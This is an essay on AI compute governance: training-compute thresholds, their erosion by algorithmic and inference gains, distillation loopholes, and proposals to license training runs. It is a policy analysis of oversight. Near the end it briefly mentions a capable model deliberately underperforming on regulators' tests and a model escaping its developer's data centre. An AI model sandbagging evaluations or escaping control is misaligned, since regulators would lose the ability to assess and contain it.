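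As algorithms improve and dangerous models take less compute to train, the threshold has to come down. Barnett argues that compute governance would probably become infeasible if progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks this would be "almost impossible" to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. He also thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would need some restrictions on the research itself.

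At the same time, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are ordinary by current standards. Companies and governments that see this want to raise the threshold, while people worried about dangerous models that take little compute to train want to lower it.

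The EU now faces this choice over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP that negotiators settled on in 2023. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, they are 27 times as efficient now, so a run of 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to one of 2.7 × 10^27 with 2023 methods. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would exempt models with up to 270 times the effective compute that the original rule allowed. That might be justified if the original threshold was far too cautious.

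### More followers and a moving frontier

Algorithmic improvements let small developers reproduce last year's model, and they also help the largest developers build a better one. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) call the first result the access effect, meaning that more people can afford a given level of performance over time, and the second the performance effect, meaning that a given budget buys more performance.

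The cost of training in dollars falls with cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a rate of hardware improvement of about 1.5 times a year. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, a given capability would become 4.5 times cheaper annually. Only the algorithmic gain would reduce the FLOP needed, so only that gain matters for a threshold set in FLOP.

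Suppose a leader trains with 10^27 FLOP, a follower trains with 10^25, and neither changes its budget. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the follower matches the leader's present model after 4.2 years. By then the leader has had the same improvements and still has 100 times as much compute. In practice, leaders' budgets have also been growing, which puts them further ahead.

The leader's advantage lasts only while extra performance is useful. Pilz and colleagues describe "performance ceilings", where a task is essentially solved and better models add little. Reading handwritten digits reached that point in the early 2000s. Some dangerous capabilities might have a ceiling too. If a model can already guide someone through making a pathogen, the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't make the first one safer. The leader may be able to use its stronger AI for defence, for example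 to detect cyberattacks. But Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

They assume that everyone gets new methods at the same time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of the gains comes from proprietary methods, so capabilities may spread more slowly than this assumption implies. Open-weight models speed up the spread, since their users don't need to train anything.

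Under the fast threat model, the developer most likely to produce a sudden jump is already well above the current thresholds, so their erosion hardly matters. The threshold identifies the right company, but a jump from better algorithms may not push the company past another threshold. Much depends on what the law requires for unreleased models. California and New York require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model to outsiders. Before that, the state normally gets a quarterly summary of internal risks, and only from large developers.

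In a multipolar world, the main problem is that better algorithms erode the threshold. The leader's training run shows that a capability exists and is dangerous. The access effect then determines how long governments have to lower the threshold or build defences before followers can reach that capability without reporting anything. Gradual harm depends on how much work people hand to AI, so it makes little difference whether the model took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train.

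### The case against fixed thresholds, and the defence

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models regularly overtake much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. When she wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26, so the rule did nothing about harms from existing systems. She concludes that thresholds in their present form will probably fail to reduce risk.

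Later evidence supports much of this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. In Scher's dataset, Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and scored below 30 on the benchmark index, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9. Only Llama, the weaker model, is above the EU's threshold. Some of DeepSeek's score comes from computing for longer when it answers. Narrow scientific models can use even less training compute. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train.

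Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), though they agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argue that officials should use a threshold as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, then use evaluations to decide what precautions each of those models needs. Compute has practical advantages over other measures as a first filter. It is easy to calculate, outsiders can in principle verify it, and developers know it before training starts, whereas a benchmark score is available only once the model exists.

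Heim and Koessler's argument is convincing about false alarms. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer wastes some money on evaluations. The argument is weaker for dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because nobody examines them, and falling compute requirements produce this kind of error. The European Commission can designate smaller models, which is a partial remedy, but someone has to notice the model first. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Hooker also recommends thresholds that adjust over time and are used alongside other measures of risk, and Heim and Koessler want regulators to update the number.

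### Keeping the rule up to date

Both the EU and California planned for revision, but neither has an automatic formula. The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 with a regular review. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

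California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. An earlier draft of the law let the Attorney General adjust the definition directly, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Each change therefore needs a new law. If required compute falls tenfold a year, a threshold that was right at one review would be ten times too high by the next, before the legislature had voted on a change. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, adds that it is unclear what evidence should justify a change or what procedure should be used to make it.

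A relative threshold, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would adjust automatically. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10^26. They estimate that the relative rule would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year, a steady workload for a small regulator.

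But a relative threshold covers only developers near the frontier. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of three, the ratio between them grows fifteenfold each year. The rule therefore suits the fast threat model but works badly in the multipolar one. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. Under California's law, the department is to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A relative threshold does poorly on both criteria because it keeps moving and depends on a figure that is often secret.

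Capability triggers avoid using compute as a proxy. A law could apply to any model that tests show can assist with, say, biological weapons, however little compute was used to train it. The EU's power to designate models is a loose version of this, and California requires large developers to define their own capability thresholds. But a model can be tested only once it exists, and by then it may already be in use inside the company or on the internet. Benchmarks are also easy for developers to target. Capability triggers therefore work best as a supplement to a compute threshold, covering models that fall below it, provided that somebody tests those smaller models.

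The last approach, proposed by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), is to regulate companies instead of models. They would base duties on a characteristic of the developer, such as very high spending on AI research and development. The rules would then cover everything the company does, including internal research and models it never releases, and the company couldn't escape them by using more efficient algorithms. This approach fits the fast threat model better than any limit on individual training runs.

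American law has partly moved from compute thresholds to revenue thresholds. New York originally used compute to define its top tier of developers, then replaced that test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Both states still require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company with high revenue but only smaller models isn't covered. Revenue is a poor guide to danger because a start-up could raise billions and train a frontier model before selling anything. Research spending would be a better test.

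Neither company-level rules nor a threshold that rises with the frontier can cover a developer that trails the frontier and spends little. To cover that developer through compute, regulators would have to set an absolute threshold and lower it every year. Some proposals for an international ban already start as low as 10^24 FLOP, and at that level a regulator would need to know about clusters of a few hundred chips.

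## Adjusting thresholds for inference compute and post-training

Better algorithms weaken a training-compute threshold, and so do several techniques that improve a model after most of its training is over. Some of these techniques use no training compute, so they don't count toward the threshold.

### Improving a model after pre-training

Pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, has traditionally taken most of the compute. Post-training then makes the model more useful, and today relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model in post-training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025),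 a study for the European Commission's research service.

A finished model can also do more when it is run differently. It can write a longer chain of reasoning before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Engineers can put it inside a "scaffold", a program that lets it run code, search the web and pass parts of a job to other copies of itself. Distillation, or training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, can give the smaller model much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

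Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort improvements that don't come from the base model into three kinds. "Inference gain" comes from more computation per task. They cite a model with 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, by using extra inference in a new way. "Systems gain" comes from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning. For example, Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. "Asset gain" comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified data on pathogens.

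Distillation and ordinary reinforcement learning fall outside this scheme because they change the model itself. The distinction matters to regulators because a developer can add up the compute it spends on post-training, but inference and systems gains often appear after release, when others are using the model.

### How much extra inference helps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested this more widely than anyone else. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual, and let the models submit new answers repeatedly. The table shows how much the average score rose on five of the benchmarks between the usual budget and the larger one.

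| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
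| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains in software partly reflect usual budgets that were already large.

Extra inference made a big difference on the other two benchmarks, which test hacking. One is a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

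Extra inference compute helps most when a model gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Hackers get this feedback without extra work, since an exploit either works or fails. Someone making a pathogen would presumably need slow and risky laboratory work to get it, so inference scaling probably raises the danger from models below the threshold faster in hacking than in biology.

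*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but after some point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before, and starting a fresh attempt became a better use of tokens than continuing the old one.

Some of the improvement doesn't substitute for training. Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that big jobs take a model more tokens for the same reason they take a person more hours. AISI's data fit this, with a one-minute task taking thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. So part of the rise from 2 hours to 14 comes from giving the model enough tokens to finish. An evaluator should allow those tokens anyway, but the improvement they bring isn't evidence that a small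 model can replace a large one.

### Ord's first argument: inference at deployment

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how this trend could affect thresholds. His rule of thumb is that multiplying inference by ten is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would therefore gain 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform roughly like a 10^27 model. It would fall below both the EU and the American thresholds while outperforming models that exceed them. Users could reserve the extra inference for a few important tasks instead of using it on every query.

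In February 2025, Ord thought inference scaling could make compute thresholds unworkable. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) said only that it complicates them, because large models also benefit from inference compute and the gains often level off.

If most new compute does go into deployment, Ord expects several other things to change:

- **Open weights.** Downloading a model saves the cost of training but not the cost of running it. If running it is the main expense, open-weight models become less useful and somewhat less dangerous, and stealing a closed model is less worthwhile. The exception is someone who needs only a few answers, for example about a chemical weapon, and can afford a lot of inference for each.
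- **Data centres.** Training works best with all the chips in one place, whereas inference can be spread over many sites. Governments would learn less from watching the largest data centres.
- **The first human-level systems.** If such a system needs 100 times as much inference, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips. It might at first cost more than a human worker, which would give researchers and officials some time to study it before it transformed the economy.

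The last of these is mildly reassuring under the fast threat model, because an AI that is expensive to run can't immediately do the work of millions of people. The threat to thresholds arises mainly under the multipolar model. The leading developers are above the thresholds anyway, so followers and users of open weights gain most from running a small model for longer.

### Testing the trade-off

During a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla checked Ord's argument against public data (*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, 2026). He matched benchmark results and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He then grouped the runs by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

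Scores rose as models used more tokens, then levelled off, in every half-year period examined. Newer models levelled off at higher token counts. At any given token budget, models with more training compute scored higher, so the best results needed both more training compute and more tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla estimated how much extra inference compensates for less training compute by looking at a score of 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach that score, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He reports that 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference makes up for one order of magnitude less training compute, but the arithmetic is wrong. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives 14.4, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 would be a factor of 25. The error doesn't change his conclusion,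 because both figures fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude given by an earlier Epoch AI analysis.

The comparison also counts tokens rather than compute, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the standard recipe for efficient training, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so generating fourteen times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute. This figure is rough because many models depart from the recipe, but the trade is probably better for someone avoiding a threshold than either 1.2 or 1.4 suggests.

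OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, make a cleaner comparison because the company released them on the same day. The larger one used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. Its score also rose 5.15 times as steeply with extra inference on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks. Each slope comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the exact ratios don't mean much. But if the pattern holds, then for difficult tasks, which probably include most of the dangerous ones, extra inference is a poor substitute for training.

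Even so, the price of inference is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla calculated what it cost to run Artificial Analysis's set of benchmarks with the cheapest model that reached a given score. The median decline was 73-fold a year. A weighted average gave an implausible 32,000-fold, mostly because of o1, OpenAI's expensive first reasoning model. Leaving out the score level that o1 distorted lowered the average to 27-fold. These rates are far above the usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains, partly because they also include the effects of cheaper hardware and smaller models. At 27-fold to 73-fold a year, a result that costs 14 times too much today would be affordable in seven to ten months.

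The study relies on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and its data covers only single runs, not many attempts followed by a choice of the best. McFadyen and colleagues also show that a plateau can come from tight limits on the test rather than from the model.

Ord's example looks too pessimistic on this evidence. At 14 times the tokens for each order of magnitude, making up three orders would take about 3,000 times the tokens, and the curves generally flatten well before that. Making up one order of magnitude is realistic, though, and enough to matter. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that R1, trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, matched the reported performance of o1. R1's training compute is about a third of the EU's threshold.

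### Ord's second argument: inference during training

A developer can also use inference to make training data. It runs a model for a long time on hard problems, keeps the best answers and trains the next model on them. On its own, this mostly relieves a shortage of good data. Ord is concerned about what happens if the developer repeats the process many times.

DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It started with a neural network that made random guesses about good moves. Using the network to search many moves ahead made the program play much better, but more slowly. The program played 25,000 games against itself this way, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. This improved the network, which in turn improved the search, and the cycle began again.

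Within 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional.

Ord calls this "iterated distillation and amplification" and thinks it might work for language models. It could also stall, because nobody can score an essay or a business plan as reliably as a game of Go, and because each round might need a bigger model or years of engineering. In October 2025 Ord added that no laboratory had yet been seen to do it successfully with language models.

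More recent evidence is mixed. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are now in place, since inference is cheap and getting cheaper as developers train smaller models on more data. He can't tell from public data whether anyone is running the loop. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied a related process, in which AI agents post-train other models. Using more tokens helped on easy benchmarks, though about 90% of the improvement in school mathematics came in the first half of the budget. On harder benchmarks, performance soon stopped improving because the agents spent the extra tokens refining the strategy they had already chosen.

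This argument matters for the fast threat model because the improvement would happen inside one company, perhaps with much less time between rounds than between large pre-training runs. The reassuring consequences of the first argument would also no longer hold. A distilled model performs well without extra inference, so its developer could run many copies at once, and anyone who stole it could run it cheaply.

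Outsiders might not notice. Ord expects such a model to exceed the EU's threshold but says that oversight begins only when a company puts it on the European market. Others read the law more broadly. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu says that a developer's duties run from the start of pre-training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act covers internal use with narrow exceptions, but adds that the practical rules are undeveloped.

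### Counting post-training and synthetic data

The obvious repair is to count all the compute that goes into a model. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it made Grok 4, so a rule that covered only pre-training would have missed half of the total. The European Commission (2025) took the broad approach in its guidelines, with some exceptions:

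| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and all later updates to the weights | Training the stronger model used in distillation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights built into the model | Training separate models that score its answers |
| | Safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments |

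If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. This addresses Ord's second argument fairly well, at least on paper, since the loop he describes consists largely of generating and filtering data.

Distillation is the biggest gap in training-compute thresholds. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model with a trillion parameters, then uses that model to generate a trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company keeps the best tenth of the tokens and uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on them. The smaller model's official total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold of 10^25, even though much of its ability comes from a model trained with ten times the threshold.

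Counting the stronger model's training would be a bad solution because every model distilled from it would then exceed the threshold, including tiny ones that run on a phone. Caparelli Piochi suggests making developers disclose which models they distilled from. This is sensible for companies that follow the rules, but a rival that copied a model without permission is unlikely to admit it. Erben and colleagues make a more robust proposal to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. That would catch both secret distillation and false reporting, provided the regulator has good benchmarks. They also warn that every definition of training compute encourages developers to design around it.

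MIRI's proposed treaty would set a separate limit for post-training of 10^23 FLOP per run. R1's post-training took around 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the limit would have prohibited it. Enforcement would be very hard because about 33 H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, and that is far too few to find by satellite.

### Testing at high inference budgets

Since a model's ability depends on how long it runs, evaluators can test it at several inference budgets and report how its performance changes. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. Caparelli Piochi proposes that they declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set and run dangerous-capability tests at that level. This doesn't go far enough for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times in one task. Goemans and colleagues describe a better standard, based on what someone with given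 resources could get from the model in a given time. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which more tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

These tests are the best available answer to Ord's first argument because they measure the danger directly. But they can't set a permanent upper limit on that danger. Users of an open-weight model choose how much inference compute to use, and someone may invent a better scaffold a year after release, so evaluators would have to repeat the tests.

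They also need to know which models to test. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference, which would include R1. Reasoning is now a standard feature of leading models, so in practice this may lower the threshold tenfold for almost everyone. That margin would be reasonable given the exchange rate above, as long as crossing the lower threshold leads only to tests and not to the full set of duties.

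### Limiting and monitoring inference

A threshold could instead apply to inference. Cloud companies already record each customer's token use for billing. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing inference and finds that 15 have working commercial versions, including token counts and rate limits. Monitoring the power used by individual requests is still speculative. He judges none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs its own models. Controls that depend on a cloud provider also don't reach people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

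An inference threshold low enough to catch one dangerous task would also catch a huge number of harmless ones. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need 2 × 10^19 FLOP to process 100 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's tests. That is about 14 hours on one H100 at 40% of its top speed. Real systems often generate text less efficiently, but even ten times as much compute would be trivial for a cloud provider.

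Large inference clusters are easier to find, and monitoring them makes sense for activities that need huge amounts of compute, such as serving millions of users or generating a frontier model's training data. A cluster that generated training data around the clock might look unusual, since it would run a lot of inference with little customer traffic. But a company could spread data generation over many sites, and an outside observer would have trouble distinguishing it from other internal uses.

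For smaller users, Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud providers combine several weak signals. A sudden jump in inference and an automated warning about dangerous content might together justify a closer look at a customer whose stated business doesn't explain either. They acknowledge that privacy law, cost and confidential workloads could each prevent this, and that heavy inference may soon be too common to stand out.

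## Licensing large training runs before they start

A developer whose model crosses one of these thresholds may have to test it, document it or report on it, but doesn't need permission to train it. Under a licensing system, the developer would need a regulator's permission for a large run. It would describe the run in advance, and the regulator could approve it, attach conditions, refuse it or stop it partway through.

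### How a licence would work

No country licenses training runs yet, and most proposals leave the procedure vague. One of the more detailed proposals is in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He proposes tiered licences. Developers of weaker systems would only notify the regulator, while those in the top tier would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and control before development. They would support these guarantees with a "safety case", a document that sets out the evidence that a system is acceptably safe, and independent groups would audit it. Aguirre thinks licensing probably needs a new agency.

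Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of top speed, the run takes about 145 days. A workable application might look like this:

| What the company submits | How the regulator could check it |
|---|---|
| Planned compute, including post-training and synthetic data | Recalculate it from the size of the model and its training data |
| Number, type and location of the chips | Consult a chip registry and visit the site |
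| Expected capabilities | Examine results from smaller models of the same design |
| Security for the weights, including copies saved during training | Hire outsiders to try to steal them |
| Planned tests, and the results that would stop the run | Repeat some tests independently, with a large inference budget |

Oversight would continue after approval. Training software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, which evaluators can test during the run. If the licence required reviews after 1, 2 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, they would fall on about days 29, 58 and 116. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $4.8 million a day, so pausing for a week at each review would add about $100 million to a bill of $700 million. The company could recover some of that by using the chips for other work. The regulator could instead let training continue during the tests, but the model may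 be more dangerous by the time the results arrive.

The licence also has to cover use inside the company. Otherwise the developer could finish training and run thousands of copies internally before anyone reviewed the model for release. The licence might limit who can use the model and for which tasks, and require the developer to apply again before substantial further training.

Finally, the regulator needs a way to halt a run. Aguirre proposes chips that perform a fixed amount of training or inference and then need fresh permission to continue, so the regulator could stop a model by withholding permission. He believes today's chips already have what a first version needs. But no working prototype of tamper-resistant metering exists, so for now the regulator would have to issue a legal order to the company and the data centre, and send inspectors to check that they obeyed it.

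### Permission, notification and disclosure

People often call any rule about frontier AI "licensing", but most such rules don't let a government refuse anything before training.

| Duty on the developer | What it lets the state do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Get permission to train | Refuse or stop the run | None in force |
| Get permission to release | Keep a finished model from the public | China's rules for public generative AI; several US bills |
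| Notify the state | Learn about the run | EU AI Act; the revoked 2023 US order |
| Disclose safety practices | Punish false statements and broken commitments | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 |

As of December 2026, the EU comes closest to imposing a duty on developers before training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Notice can be due before training begins, because companies plan their compute months ahead and the Commission's guidelines expect them to estimate the total before a large run. But the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to the European market, so it does little about a model that stays inside an American company.

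Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a qualifying training run, so a newcomer has no duties under the law until then. An established large developer must already follow its published safety framework, which it wrote itself. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which can refuse them, but only at launch.

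### From the 2023 proposals to a cap on compute

Licensing became a mainstream idea in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain scale and be able to revoke those licences. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards, either before development or before wide deployment. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a one-page framework under which an independent body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for risky uses such as facial recognition.

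Most later bills were narrower or did not advance. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Congress Docket, 2024) proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Its sponsors introduced it on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it got no further than referral to a committee.

Hawley tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would require testing by the Department of Energy, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The text on Congress.wiki would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Because this controls release, on the most natural reading a company could still train the model and use it internally. The minimum fine is also only about a fifth of the daily cost of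 running the cluster in the example above.

Aguirre's 2025 proposal goes much further. Besides licences, he wants hard limits that apply however good the safety case is. No AI output could draw on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Because new regulation takes time, he would also make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems strictly liable for harm, so they would pay even if nobody proved negligence. Developers with a good safety case would be exempt.

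If the largest runs have just passed 10^26 FLOP and keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach the total limit of 10^27 in about 17 months. The speed limit is much looser, since a system that uses 100 billion parameters per token could process 500 million tokens a second without exceeding it. Aguirre argues that such caps could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, though he accepts that they might need to fall as algorithms improve, or that compute might stop being a useful measure.

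### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious American bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU's law. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

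The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the department could adjust the definition of "advanced" and would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

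According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would also submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment. A company would therefore need permission to operate and to release, but its plan for a particular run may be only a notification. A true training licence would require the department to approve each plan before the run started.

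The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and this ban may matter more than the charter. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first of six such traits as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use, because the sponsors' press release describes today's AI as able to automate research. A court might apply the trait only to systems that automate the whole research process, which would spare more models. But the definition covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and if courts read that broadly, a licensing department would have few frontier models left to license.

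The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats are about to take over, and Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support this narrower bill.

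### Why control is easier before training

All of these proposals accept some delay in exchange for control, and Barnett makes the main argument for imposing that control before the model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. A government that wants to prevent training has to watch large data centres, but if it waits until the model is trained, it may have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. If one copy needs eight GPUs, the 100,000 that trained the model could run 12,500 copies the day training ended.

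Training is also hard to undo. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. And once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, it will be under great pressure to use it. Barnett thinks the temptation may be strongest for models that automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of, say, a model that can design a weapon.

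The argument for licensing training runs before they start is strongest when copies of the model can leave the developer's data centre. While the weights stay there, a regulator can watch the same chips that it watched during training. Theft, open release or the model's own escape would put copies on other chips, and a regulator can't count on advance warning of any of them. Barnett also notes that the sharp difference between training and running a model is a feature of current methods and may not last.

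### A dangerous jump during or after the run

Under the fast threat model, suppose first that the company's model becomes dangerous on day 50 of its licensed run. Licensing suits this case best. The regulator knows about the run, has staff assigned to it and receives a saved copy of the model for testing on day 58. If the tests reveal the danger, the regulator can order a halt before the company starts using the finished model.

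The tests might not reveal the jump. An unfinished model hasn't had most of its post-training, so it will often perform worse than it could, and evaluators would have to give the copy some quick post-training to see what it can do. A sufficiently capable model might also do badly on purpose. If the regulator halted the run, it would still have to make sure that nobody used or stole the saved copies. Even so, a licence with frequent reviews would have a reasonable chance of catching the jump, whereas a permit based only on the original plan would miss it.

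The company could still improve the model after it passes every review. In about five hours, the cluster in the example could do as much post-training as DeepSeek's R1 received, and a better scaffold would need no post-training. The company might also discover an algorithm that is 50 times as efficient and use it to train an equally capable new model with 10^25 FLOP in less than three days. If the licence threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the company wouldn't have to apply for a licence for that run.

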